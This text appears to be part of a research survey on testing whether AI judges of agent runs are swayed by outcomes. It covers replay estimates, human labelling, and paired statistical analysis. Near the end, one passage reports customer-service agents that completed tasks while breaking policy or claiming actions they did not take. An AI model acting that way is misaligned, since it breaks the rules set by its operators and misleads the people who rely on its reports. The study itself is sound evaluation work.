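A successful repair scores 0, an action that changes nothing scores −1, and one that breaks something scores −2 or less. The simulated network matched the benchmark's network on 98.2% of turns, and the researchers discarded any run with a mismatch.

The formula compares each action with what someone who could see every fault would do. About half of the agents' actions only inspected the network, and all of these scored −1. Labarta and colleagues consider these inspections redundant because the agent already gets a table of which computers can reach one another. But the table doesn't show which part is broken, so inspecting the network before changing anything may well be sensible. The agents that repaired more networks also inspected more (a correlation of 0.78). The scores are a good measure of progress towards a repair, but a judge assessing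 whether actions were sound could reasonably disagree with them on about half of all actions.

### Running the agent again from the same point

Calculating an action's value requires the probabilities of everything that could happen next, which few real environments provide. A tester can instead estimate the value by returning to the point just before the step, taking the action, and letting the agent continue. The tester repeats this many times and averages the results.

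Researchers used this method on maths problems before applying it to agents. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) labelled each step of a maths solution by sampling ways to finish from that step and checking whether they reached the right answer, which removed the need for human labels. Returning to an earlier step is easy in maths because the tester only has to delete some text. With agents, the tester also has to restore any files, databases and websites that the agent changed. Labarta and colleagues cite AgentPRM as an extension of the method to agents, and DoVer (2025) tested explanations of agents' failures by intervening in the runs. By 2026, researchers were running thousands of continuations from points within real runs.

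*What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) has a clear version of the calculation for agents that play visual games. It restores the same game state before each candidate action, then lets the same unchanged model choose all later moves. With *K* continuations, the estimated value of action *a* is

*Q̂*(*a*) = (1/*K*) × sum over continuations of (final score − score at the restored state)

Using the same model for every candidate means that a difference between two values comes from the actions or from chance.

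Chance is the main expense. If each continuation succeeds with probability *p*, the standard error of the estimated success rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *K*)

With *p* near 50%, 4 continuations give a standard error of 0.25 and 32 give 0.088. Comparing two actions combines the noise of both estimates, so with *K* continuations of each action, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 / *K*). Reducing it to 0.05 takes 200 continuations of each action. The 95% interval then extends about 0.10 either side of the estimate, and halving its width would take 800 of each. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) adds that extra continuations reduce the error less than this formula implies if they are correlated, for example because they share some of their randomness.

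Experiments sometimes make small samples look better than they are. *ForkGRPO* (2026) estimated values at points within maths solutions, then compared estimates from small samples with a reference estimate from 32 continuations. The last row of the table shows how often a sample agreed with the reference on whether a value had risen or fallen between neighbouring points.

| Continuations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
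|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in value | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Same direction as the reference | 74.4% | 84.1% | 92.3% | 94.8% |

*ForkGRPO* settles on eight continuations as a good compromise. But the smaller samples were drawn from the same 32 continuations as the reference, so they shared its errors. Their measured error would probably have been larger against an independent reference. Eight may be enough for training, where noise partly averages out over many steps, but it is too few to decide whether one step in one run was a mistake.

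### Whose future, and in which world?

A replay label measures a step's value to the agent that continues the run. In the card example, sending now would score better if a careful agent continued, and asking first would score better if a careless one did. If a weak agent fails from every point in a run, replay cannot reveal a serious mistake, because the estimated chance of success is zero both before and after it. Labarta and colleagues rejected replay partly for this reason, since the weaker agents in their study committed most of the harmful actions.

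Strong agents have the opposite problem. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. The agent succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. Only 21 tasks had two to six successes, the range in which the researchers thought a failed run could reveal where things had gone wrong. They then estimated the chance of success at many points along 47 failed runs on these tasks, using an average of 331 continuations per run.

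*Executable Prefix Values* also had four AI judges mark the first mistake in each run, and measured the agent's chance of success before and after 95 of the marked steps. The chance did not fall at 64 of these steps, fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by 0.2 or more at four. The paper concludes that judges' labels are a poor guide to where an agent lost the task, which matters to a developer deciding where to restart the agent.

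But these results don't show that the marked steps were sound. Of the judges' 162 labels, 43 came after the agent had almost no chance of success left, and a careless edit at that stage can't lower the chance much further. At other steps, the agent might have made a real mistake that it usually corrects. In both cases, a judge could be right that the step was unsound even though the replay label is right that it barely changed the chance of success. The estimates are also noisy, because they used as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step. With success near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.18, so a real fall of 0.1 would often not show up.

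A less obvious problem is that restoring the environment also restores facts the agent could not see. If the card was already closed at the saved point, it stays closed in every continuation, and sending the money is worth 8 points each time, even with a careful agent. The tester therefore ends up with the all-knowing oracle's label. Running more continuations would not help, because the error isn't caused by noise. The tester can fix this by redrawing the card's status for each continuation, using the probabilities given what the agent knew, as the *STOCKTAKE* oracle does with its hidden conditions.

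The same problem keeps replay from detecting silent faults. If an order is eligible for a full refund, it is eligible in every continuation, so skipping the eligibility check never leads to a wrong refund. Replay would therefore give the same label to a step that checks eligibility and one that skips the check. Sampling new orders, some of them ineligible, would reveal the difference.

A step's label can also reflect luck in the recorded run. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, replayed 1,864 runs and gave the agent one of four kinds of help after every step but the last, producing about 82,000 continuations. They measured the benefit of the help as the continuation's score minus the original run's score, so luck in the original run affects the result. They say this measures the value of intervening at a step, not whether the step was correct.

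Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time from some point, and advice given there has no effect. Continuations with the advice will score on average 0.3 lower than an original run that succeeded and 0.7 higher than one that failed, so the advice will seem harmful after a success and helpful after a failure. Subtracting the average score of several continuations without advice, instead of the original run's score, would avoid this because that average does not depend on how the original run ended.

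Even a well-designed replay may not detect a step's effect. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), He, Shi and colleagues examined 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a software problem. They defined a step's effect as the expected change in the result if the agent had taken a different action after the same prefix. The effects were too weak to locate with the resources they considered feasible. This is a reason to use replay mainly for a few important decisions, such as whether to delete a file, rather than for routine steps.

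### Asking people

Experts can label a step in any environment they understand, including one that nobody can simulate or replay, but they may disagree. Helzner points out that an answer key of correct decisions is expensive to make and depends on which experts the researchers ask. He could not produce a credible one for his own study of insurance claims.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent human-labelled collections discussed here, with 8,509 labelled steps from 1,000 runs in which agents answered questions, used software tools or served customers. Annotators gave each step +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

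Other collections record only the step that did the most to cause a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators read failed runs by teams of agents. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had annotators look for the critical error in customer-service and coding runs. The table gives agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. The studies used different statistics and questions, so small differences between the figures mean little.

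| Collection | What annotators had | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Whole runs, official solutions and labels from three AI models | 0.767 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Whole failed runs | 0.64 |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, customer service | Failed runs and a model's suggested labels | 0.91 |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, coding | Failed runs and a model's suggested labels | 0.674 |

The figure for coding leaves out the hardest cases, because the researchers dropped 24 of the 110 runs in which no two of the three annotators had chosen the same step. Reading the same official solution and the same suggestions may also have increased agreement between annotators. Fan and colleagues argue that their annotators thought independently, because the final labels matched those of the three models only 67% to 72% of the time, but that doesn't rule out an effect from the shared material.

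Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy when everyone knows the outcome. Suppose two experts both give a sound refund step a score of 9 when the task succeeds and 7 when it fails. They agree perfectly with each other and with any judge that gives the same scores, even though that judge's outcome sensitivity is two points. This judge would look better in tests against their labels than one that gave the step a 9 both times. The same concern applies to the annotators who checked Rosset and colleagues' verifier.

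### How annotation rules let the ending in

Nobody seems to have measured how much a run's outcome affected the labels in these collections. Fan and colleagues' annotators labelled 32% to 65% of steps as wrong in failed runs, depending on the kind of task, and 4% to 14% in successful ones. Most of that gap may reflect real differences in the steps, since mistakes cause failures. Part of it comes from a rule that once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it is also labelled wrong (−1) until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Some of the rest could be outcome bias, but we can't tell how much from the averages.

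In other collections, the instructions refer directly to how a run ended. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) asks annotators to choose one responsible agent for every failed run, even if no agent made an obvious mistake, so an agent would be blamed even for a failure caused purely by bad luck. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators used the evaluation results to help locate where a run had gone wrong. The researchers had already removed runs that failed only because of an infrastructure fault. That makes sense for a study of agents' errors, but it removes the sound steps with bad endings that a test of outcome bias needs.

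*CodeTracer* (2026) gives annotators the reference solution and a separate set of rules for runs that pass every test. In those runs, an incorrect change that the agent later replaced counts as "trial and error". The annotation rules do protect agents from some bad luck. If a network timeout makes a setup step fail, annotators mark the step as incorrect only if the agent could have avoided the problem, which they check in the environment.

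Hiding the result is not enough if the annotator can read the rest of the run, because later steps often reveal how it is going. *Executable Prefix Values* had a software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 label the same 40 runs, with all the steps visible but the outcomes hidden. Each marked a mistake in at most one of the ten successful runs, while two of the four main AI judges marked mistakes in eight. But the engineer and Claude chose the same answer in only 15 of the 30 failed runs.

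He and colleagues explain why those later steps distort a label. The later steps result partly from the step being judged and partly from other causes, such as the difficulty of the task, so someone who uses them to judge the step can easily blame it for problems it didn't cause. When the researchers let AI judges see the later steps, the judges systematically changed which steps they blamed, and human annotators may do the same.

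### Labelling before the ending is known

The safest human label comes from someone who has seen only the prefix and the action. Hiring a separate expert for each step would be very expensive, because each would have to read the run up to that point. One expert can label a whole run in a single reading if the software reveals it gradually. The expert reads the first action and scores it. The software then locks the score and reveals the tool's response and the next action. This repeats until the end of the run, so the expert scores every action before seeing its result.

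The expert should not know whether the researchers chose the run because it failed, and the collection should include similar numbers of successes and failures. Otherwise, the expert will expect a mistake and may find one. Two experts should label each run independently, and the researchers should keep the steps on which they disagree. Dropping those steps would leave mostly easy ones, and Baron and Hershey's medical cases suggest that outcomes can shift ratings considerably when a decision is close.

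The tester can measure the experts' own outcome bias with little extra work by having a second group of experts score the same steps after reading one of the two endings of a matched pair. If the scores after a failure are two points lower than those after a success, labels from experts who know the ending are unsuitable for this test, and the tester should use the blind group's labels.

Experts who don't know the outcome can still make the same mistake as each other. Baron and Hershey's participants preferred the needless X-ray by a wide margin whichever ending they read. Hiding the ending would not have fixed this, because their error was not doing the calculation. It therefore helps to include some steps whose quality the tester already knows from a built-in fault or a calculation. If experts score a skipped eligibility check as highly as a completed one, their other labels deserve less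 trust.

Built-in faults are probably the best choice for a first test of outcome bias, because they are exact and take almost no extra work once the environment exists. A few hundred steps labelled by blind experts would then show whether the result extends to mistakes agents make on their own. Replay is better suited to measuring how much a step contributed to the outcome, unless the tester can redraw the facts hidden from the agent.

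| Source of the label | Cost | Main source of error | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in fault | A scripted environment, then almost nothing per label | Faults may be unusually obvious, and all count equally | Whether the step followed the procedure |
| Calculation | A full model of the environment, then little per label | Wrong probabilities or points, or an oracle that sees hidden facts | Expected result, given the agent's information and a stated later policy |
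| Replay | About 200 runs per action for a standard error of 0.05 in a comparison | Chance, and hidden facts that stay the same in every run | How much the step changed this agent's chance of success |
| Outcome-blind experts | Skilled reading time for every run | Disagreement and shared misconceptions | How sound the step looked to experts at the time |

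## How should the paired scores be analysed?

Suppose a tester has written eight refund requests. In each one, the agent follows the procedure, and a random bank fault decides whether the transfer completes. A judge scores the refund step from 1 to 10 after each ending, in separate sessions. These scores are invented.

| Request | After success | After failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
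| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Each difference estimates the judge's outcome sensitivity for one step. The mean difference is 1.0, so the judge scored the same refunds an average of one point higher when the money arrived.

### An interval for the mean

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.31, so the standard error of the mean is 1.31 / √8 = 0.46. With only eight pairs, the 95% interval based on the *t* distribution extends 2.36 standard errors either side of the mean, from −0.1 to 2.1.

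Many testers would use a bootstrap instead. A program draws eight requests at random from the table, allowing repeats, and keeps both scores for each. It calculates the mean difference, repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval. For these pairs the interval is 0.1 to 1.9, which excludes zero, while the *t* interval includes it.

With only eight pairs, the bootstrap interval is probably too narrow, and the example can show the arithmetic but not test a judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated small AI evaluations and found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The method does better with more data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026)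 found that a paired bootstrap gave false positives at close to the intended 5% rate in simulations with 500 pairs.

Both methods treat the request, rather than the single score, as the unit of analysis. Suppose the judge read every record five times and gave the same score each time. The tester would have 40 differences, and treating them as independent would cut the standard error from 0.46 to 0.20 without adding information. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, warns against this. The tester should average each record's scores first, then resample requests.

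Requests may not be independent either. Mohammadi made several faulty runs from one clean parent, so he resampled the original cases rather than the runs to calculate his pooled intervals. Likewise, if a tester makes ten variations of each script, the script is the unit of analysis. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that the usual methods for grouped data give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups, and that corrections help only partly. It is therefore better to use thirty scripts with one pair each than three scripts with ten pairs each.

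Arawjo also warns against running tests on raw judge scores, because a judge's biases can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people. This applies when the scores stand in for human ratings, for example to show that one agent works better than another. In a matched test, the judge's score is itself the object of study, so the outcome sensitivity doesn't need to be corrected for those biases.

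### Shifts that cancel

Suppose a second judge reads the same eight pairs. It scores four of the refunds one point higher after success and the other four one point lower. The mean difference is

(4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 8 = 0

although the ending changed every score. The mean absolute shift, which ignores the sign, is 1. *TrajBias* found opposing shifts of this kind in coding runs, so a mean near zero is not enough to clear a judge.

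Reporting only the absolute shift would cause the opposite problem, because random variation in the scores also produces one. If repeated scores of the same record vary with standard deviation *s*, the difference between two of them has standard deviation √2 × *s*. When the noise follows a normal distribution, the average size of that difference is

√2 × *s* × √(2/π) ≈ 1.13*s*

A judge with no outcome bias and an *s* of 0.89 would therefore have a mean absolute shift of 1, the same as the second judge.

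To tell the two apart, the tester has to score unchanged records again. Yorke did this in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), with GPT-4.1 judging two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the judge with nothing changed moved the overall score by about one point out of 100 but changed the result (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, the result shifted towards one model on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

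Yorke then changed the judge's instructions to put accuracy first. The overall score moved by only half a point, while 26.9% of results changed. Reruns of the two sets of instructions changed 20.2% of results on average, which leaves an excess of 6.7 percentage points. The same subtraction works for matched pairs:

excess = average size of (success − failure) − ½ × [average size of (success − success again) + average size of (failure − failure again)]

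The tester should have the judge read the same record a second time for both endings, because its scores may be less consistent after one ending than after the other. In Yorke's study, the rerun changed between 2.0% and 21.2% of results, depending on the instructions.

A positive excess is evidence that the ending, or the wording that came with it, affects individual scores. It tends to understate how much, because noise and real shifts do not simply add. Variances do add if the noise is independent:

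variance of the differences = variance of the real shifts + 2*s*²

The first judge's differences have a variance of 1.71. If *s* is 0.60, noise accounts for 0.72 of that, leaving 0.99 for variation in the real shifts. The real shifts would then have a mean of one point and a standard deviation of about one point, so the ending would matter a great deal for some refunds and hardly at all for others. Eight pairs are too few to establish this, but a few hundred could be enough.

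### How much do repeat scores vary?

The value of 0.60 comes from *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026). Two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions on a scale from 1 to 10, and each model scored every answer 50 times. At that level of noise, two scores for the same answer differ by about 0.68 points on average. The answers averaged 9.3 to 9.4, close to the top of the scale, so the noise could be larger for steps that score near the middle.

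Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably remove the noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four judges repeat the same comparisons ten times at temperature 0. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict varied at all. Testers therefore need repeat readings most on close decisions.

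Among other judges, the amount of noise varies widely with the task. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge that checked lists of facts gave the same score in all five readings for 86% to 90% of samples, even at temperature 0.7. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), three readings of the same output agreed only 68.6% of the time. The typical gap between readings was zero, but the largest was 25 points. The factor of 1.13 does not apply when noise is usually absent but occasionally very large, so a tester should use the repeat scores themselves rather than the formula.

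Reporting the noise in points is also better than reporting a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that such statistics can describe the set of responses while appearing to describe the judge. With *s* at 0.60, the coefficient would be 0.92 for steps whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 and 0.50 for steps whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, even though the judge is equally noisy in both cases.

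A repeatable score can still be unfair. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that essay-scoring judges were self-consistent but wrong, and that each erred in its own direction. A judge could give the refund step a 9 after every success and a 6 after every failure. Repeating the scoring would measure that three-point bias more precisely but would not remove it.

### How many pairs are enough?

Kotawala gives the standard formula for the number of independent pairs:

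*N* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) × *σ* / *δ*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the paired differences and *δ* is the shift the tester wants to detect. For a test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists), *z*₂ is 0.84. To detect a shift of 0.3 points when the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the tester needs

*N* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.2 / 0.3)² ≈ 126

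Detecting half that shift takes four times as many pairs, or about 500. By the same formula, the eight pairs in the table could reliably detect only shifts of about 1.3 points or more.

Reading each record several times reduces the number of pairs needed, but not by much. If *s* is 0.60, noise makes up half of the variance of 1.44. Averaging five readings of each record cuts the noise to a fifth, which lowers the requirement from 126 pairs to 76 but raises the number of scores from 252 to 760. Even unlimited readings would still require 63 pairs. Extra readings are worthwhile when pairs are expensive, for example because experts have to label every step.

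Related pairs raise the requirement. With *m* pairs from each script and a correlation of *r* between their differences, the tester multiplies *N* by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With ten pairs per script and a correlation of 0.1, the number of pairs required would rise from 126 to about 240. The increase can be far larger. When Kotawala grouped the questions of a knowledge benchmark by subject, one comparison between two models needed 13,621 questions, though it had seemed to need only 432. A pilot run gives a rough idea of *σ*, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* cites simulations showing that pilots are usually too small to estimate the correlation well, so a cautious tester would try several values for it.

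### Sound and careless refunds together

For the two-by-two design, the tester adds a careless version of each request, in which the agent skips the eligibility check. Suppose the judge scores these careless refunds 5, 6, 5, 3, 5, 6, 4 and 4 after success, and 3, 3, 4, 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3 after failure. Each request now has four scores, from which the tester can calculate:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
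|---|---|---|
| Outcome sensitivity, sound refunds | 1.0 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| Outcome sensitivity, careless refunds | 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Quality difference (sound − careless) | 4.0 | 3.3 to 4.7 |
| Interaction | −1.0 | −2.4 to 0.4 |

Outcome sensitivity is a quarter of the quality difference for sound refunds and half of it for careless ones. For judges that only flag runs as faulty, Mohammadi's paired discrimination can replace the quality difference.

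The *interaction* measures whether the ending matters more for one kind of decision than for the other. For each request it is

(sound after success − sound after failure) − (careless after success − careless after failure)

and the tester then finds the mean and interval of these eight values as before. *Lessons from Luck* likewise analyses a difference of differences within each world.

The data in this table do not establish that the two sensitivities differ, because the interval for the interaction includes zero. The interval for careless refunds excludes zero and the one for sound refunds includes it, but that is not enough to conclude that only careless refunds are affected. Detecting an interaction takes more data because each value combines the noise of four scores. If the two sensitivities vary independently between requests, each with a standard deviation of 1.2, detecting an interaction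 of 0.3 points takes about 250 requests with four records each.

### Claiming that an effect is small

The result for the sound refunds is not significant (*p* = 0.07), but that mostly reflects the small size of the test. It does not show that the judge has no outcome bias, because the interval extends to 2.1 points, more than half the quality difference.

To claim that the effect is small, the tester should decide beforehand what size would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole 95% interval falls within that bound. Suppose the developer would not change anything over a shift of less than 0.3 points. If the true sensitivity is zero and the standard deviation is 1.2, about 170 pairs give an 80% chance that the interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3. With 126 pairs, the chance is about 60%.

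*Lessons from Luck* set such a bound at 0.10 before its main run. The estimate for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 0.047, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.075, so the effect was below the bound but probably real. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was zero, and the usual formula would give it an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. Nakayashiki instead gave an interval from −0.029 to 0.029, because an effect that appears in one world in a hundred could still be absent from a sample of about 250 worlds.

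He also simulated the analysis beforehand. When the true effect averaged zero but varied between worlds, an ordinary *t* test falsely detected an effect in up to 10.6% of simulations, so the plan required a second, more conservative test.

Missing scores can undermine a bound. *Lessons from Luck* recalculated its results with every missing answer set to the value that would most weaken the conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 10, one missing score in 126 pairs leaves the mean uncertain by 0.07 points, so five would make a bound of 0.3 hard to defend.

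A bound on the mean shift also does not limit the shift at every step. Each of the second judge's scores moves by a point, but the mean shift is zero, so the judge would pass any bound with enough pairs. The excess over repeat scoring, or separate bounds for groups chosen in advance, would reveal these shifts.

### Scores near the top of the scale

A judge that already gives a step 10 out of 10 cannot raise its score after a success. If it would have given 11 after a success and 9 after a failure, the recorded scores are 10 and 9, so a two-point shift is recorded as one point. This problem is common. In Ayyagari's study, scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, averaged 9.58 out of 10.

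The upper limit of the scale can also create a false interaction. Sound steps already score near the top, so their scores have less room to rise than those of careless steps, and the ending may seem to matter more for careless steps only for that reason. The tester should report how many scores are at 1 or 10 and include steps of middling quality. Noise measured near the top of the scale will usually underestimate the noise for middling steps, so the tester should take separate repeat readings of those.

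### Both endings in one prompt

Showing the judge both versions at once reduces some noise, because one reading produces both scores. But it also reveals what the tester has changed, and Almeida and colleagues found that showing both together could shrink or enlarge the effect of an ending. The main result should therefore come from scores given in separate sessions.

If the tester also shows the judge both versions together, half the prompts should put the success first. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer labelled as first on 21 of 29 questions. The judges also often picked a clear winner between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points. A forced choice can make a tiny shift look decisive, so the tester should not pool forced choices with differences between separate scores.

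### Yes-or-no verdicts

Some judges only state whether a step was sound. Suppose the first judge calls a refund sound whenever it would have scored that refund 8 or more. Its verdict then stays the same in four of the eight pairs. In the other four, it calls three refunds sound only after success and one only after failure.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs where the verdict changed, and calculates how often coin tosses would split them at least this unevenly. For a split of 3 to 1, this would happen 62.5% of the time, so these verdicts are no evidence of bias. Even if all the changes went in the same direction, a *p*-value below 0.05 would require at least six changed pairs. This exact version of the test is slightly too cautious, and Arawjo recommends an adjusted version called *mid-p* for small samples.

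Turning scores into verdicts discards information. Request 8's score fell from 10 to 8, but the refund is judged sound both times. Changes in verdict can also cancel out, as changes in score can. If ten refunds are judged sound only after success and ten only after failure, McNemar's test will show no difference. The report should therefore give both counts, along with the number of verdicts that change when the judge rereads an unchanged record.

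### Testing many judges or prompts

If a tester tests eight unbiased judges at the 5% level, and their errors are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one will appear biased. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. A tester who is screening many judges and can tolerate a few false alarms could use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. *evalci* applies either correction to every comparison run, including any the tester doesn't report.

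The correction also increases the required sample size. Its simplest version tests each of the eight judges at a significance level of 0.05/8, which raises the requirement from 126 pairs to about 205.

Different prompts also count as different tests, so trying prompts until one shows or hides a bias makes the final *p*-value meaningless. Across Yorke's eight sets of instructions and all their reruns, only 26.4% of prompts kept the same result. Yorke recommends choosing a few reasonable alternatives in advance and reporting all of them, each with its own unchanged rerun.

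### What to report

Another group can repeat a matched-trajectory test if the report includes:

- both versions of every record, the script or run each came from, and how the tester established the quality of each step;
- the judge's exact version, provider, settings and full prompt, and the dates of the runs;
- the number of readings per record, and whether the judge saw the two endings in separate sessions;
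- every score, including repeat, invalid and missing ones, and the share at each end of the scale;
- the outcome sensitivity for good and bad decisions separately, the interaction and the quality difference, with intervals and the unit used to calculate them;
- the repeat-scoring noise in points, for each ending;
- the main comparison, sample size and smallest effect of interest, with proof that the tester chose them before seeing the results;
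- every judge and prompt the tester tried.

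## What does a measured effect say about judges used on real runs?

A matched test measures how much the ending changes a judge's score on records built for the purpose. Developers use judges on ordinary runs, where failures contain more mistakes than successes and differ from them in other ways. Fan and colleagues found that failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of their four sets of tasks. The exception was a tool-calling set in which agents tended to give up early on hard tasks. A judge that gives long records lower scores would therefore score failures lower in most of these sets, even if the outcome itself did not affect its scores.

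### Why correct runs score higher

*AgentVidBench* (An, Jang et al., 2026) measured a gap of this kind. Agents answer 100 questions about videos by choosing which parts to inspect, and each question has 26 possible answers. A judge scores the investigation from 0 to 2 on up to five dimensions, such as whether the agent found the necessary evidence and whether its answer follows from that evidence. The average is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The judge never receives the right answer, but across 600 runs, all three judges tested gave much higher scores to runs with correct answers than to runs with incorrect ones.

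| Judge | Correct runs | Incorrect runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.922 | 0.456 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 0.856 | 0.501 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.941 | 0.571 | 0.37 |

An and colleagues treat the gap as evidence that the scores are valid. An outcome-biased judge would also produce a gap if it could work out which answers were right, and these judges often could. The judges read the agent's final answer and a list of milestones, the pieces of evidence needed to justify the right answer. One sample milestone is to read the model code on a laptop as CF-19, which effectively gives the judge the answer if the question asks for that code.

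The scoring rules also make part of the score depend on the answer, because an agent gets 0 for evidence grounding if the value that decides its answer is wrong. But losing both points on one dimension lowers the score by only 0.20, or 0.25 when four dimensions apply, so this rule alone cannot explain a gap of 0.47.

Two further tests suggest that much of the gap comes from the judge assessing the evidence correctly. For 50 questions, the researchers wrote a record that confidently gave the right answer with plausible reasoning but no tool calls. These records averaged 0.096, compared with 0.758 for real runs on the same questions. The researchers also took real runs and removed everything that supported one milestone, and the score fell by 0.41. The judge clearly responds to evidence and doesn't simply reward right answers. But neither test held the investigation fixed while changing whether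 the answer was right, so part of the gap could still come from the judge giving extra credit for a right answer.

A matched test could do this by changing the reference instead of the run. Suppose the last character of the laptop's code is unreadable in every frame the agent can get. The agent tries several frames, reports that the code is either CF-18 or CF-19, and says it is guessing CF-19. The judge scores this identical record in two separate sessions, once with a milestone that gives the code as CF-19 and once with CF-18. The guess is equally reasonable in both, so the scores for understanding the task and for reasoning from the evidence should not change. If they do, the judge is reacting to the outcome it has inferred. The scores for finding and grounding the evidence must be treated separately, because the rules require the judge to compare the agent's readings with the milestone.

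The tester would then add a careless version, in which the agent guesses after a single frame. If this version loses many points under both references and changing the reference barely changes the scores, the score gap in ordinary runs probably comes mostly from the judge's sound reading of the agent's work. If both differences are large, the gap comes from a mixture of sound reading and outcome bias.

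Even a fixed formula can produce a gap between successful and failed runs. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scores coding runs by comparing an agent's sequence of exploring, editing and testing with those of other successful runs on the same task. One version of the formula doesn't use the result of the run being scored, yet it scored a random passing run above a random failing one about 77% of the time. The researchers had chosen the formula's weights to separate passing runs from failing ones in an earlier sample, so the figure is a poor estimate of how closely quality and success are linked, but it shows that an agent's actions can reveal a good deal about the result before anyone reports it.

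### How often do process and outcome disagree?

If sound work always succeeded and careless work always failed, a judge's bonus for success would go only to runs with sound work. Real tasks vary a great deal in how far they depart from this.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement between the answer and the reasoning was extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. The researchers argue that these problems have so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom reaches the right one. Disagreement was much more common when models had to pick the better of two responses and explain why, since a guess is right half the time. The explanation was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a small specialised model's. The researchers identified flaws by comparing each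 explanation with a human critique, so they may have counted some valid points as flaws because the human did not mention them.

On harder math problems, however, disagreement between the answer and the reasoning is more common. Among solutions with correct answers, *ProcessBench* (2024) found errors in 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. But an error doesn't always undermine the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 reasoning traces with an error but the right answer. In 22 of them, the error was in an exploratory or repaired passage, a side claim, or a calculation that did not affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer.

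In customer service, successful agents often break the rules. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied three agents on τ-bench, which simulates an airline and a shop. A GPT-5 judge checked whether each agent had followed policy, described the policy and data accurately, done what it claimed, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. The last column below is calculated from the rounded success rates.

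| Agent and task | Runs that succeeded | Succeeded without a violation | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but it succeeded without a violation less often. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of the flags for each agent. They did not do the same for the successes the judge had passed, so they cannot tell how many violations it missed.

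The rates for other agents also vary. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of successful research runs. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) found that agents operating graphical interfaces strayed from the expected path or repeated actions without making progress in 51% of 1,294 successful runs. Both problems were more common when the agent had only brief instructions. For coding, Sahoo and colleagues report a much lower figure, classing 10.7% of passing runs as "Lucky Passes". The rate ranges from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, and about one in eight Lucky Passes took an unusual but valid approach.

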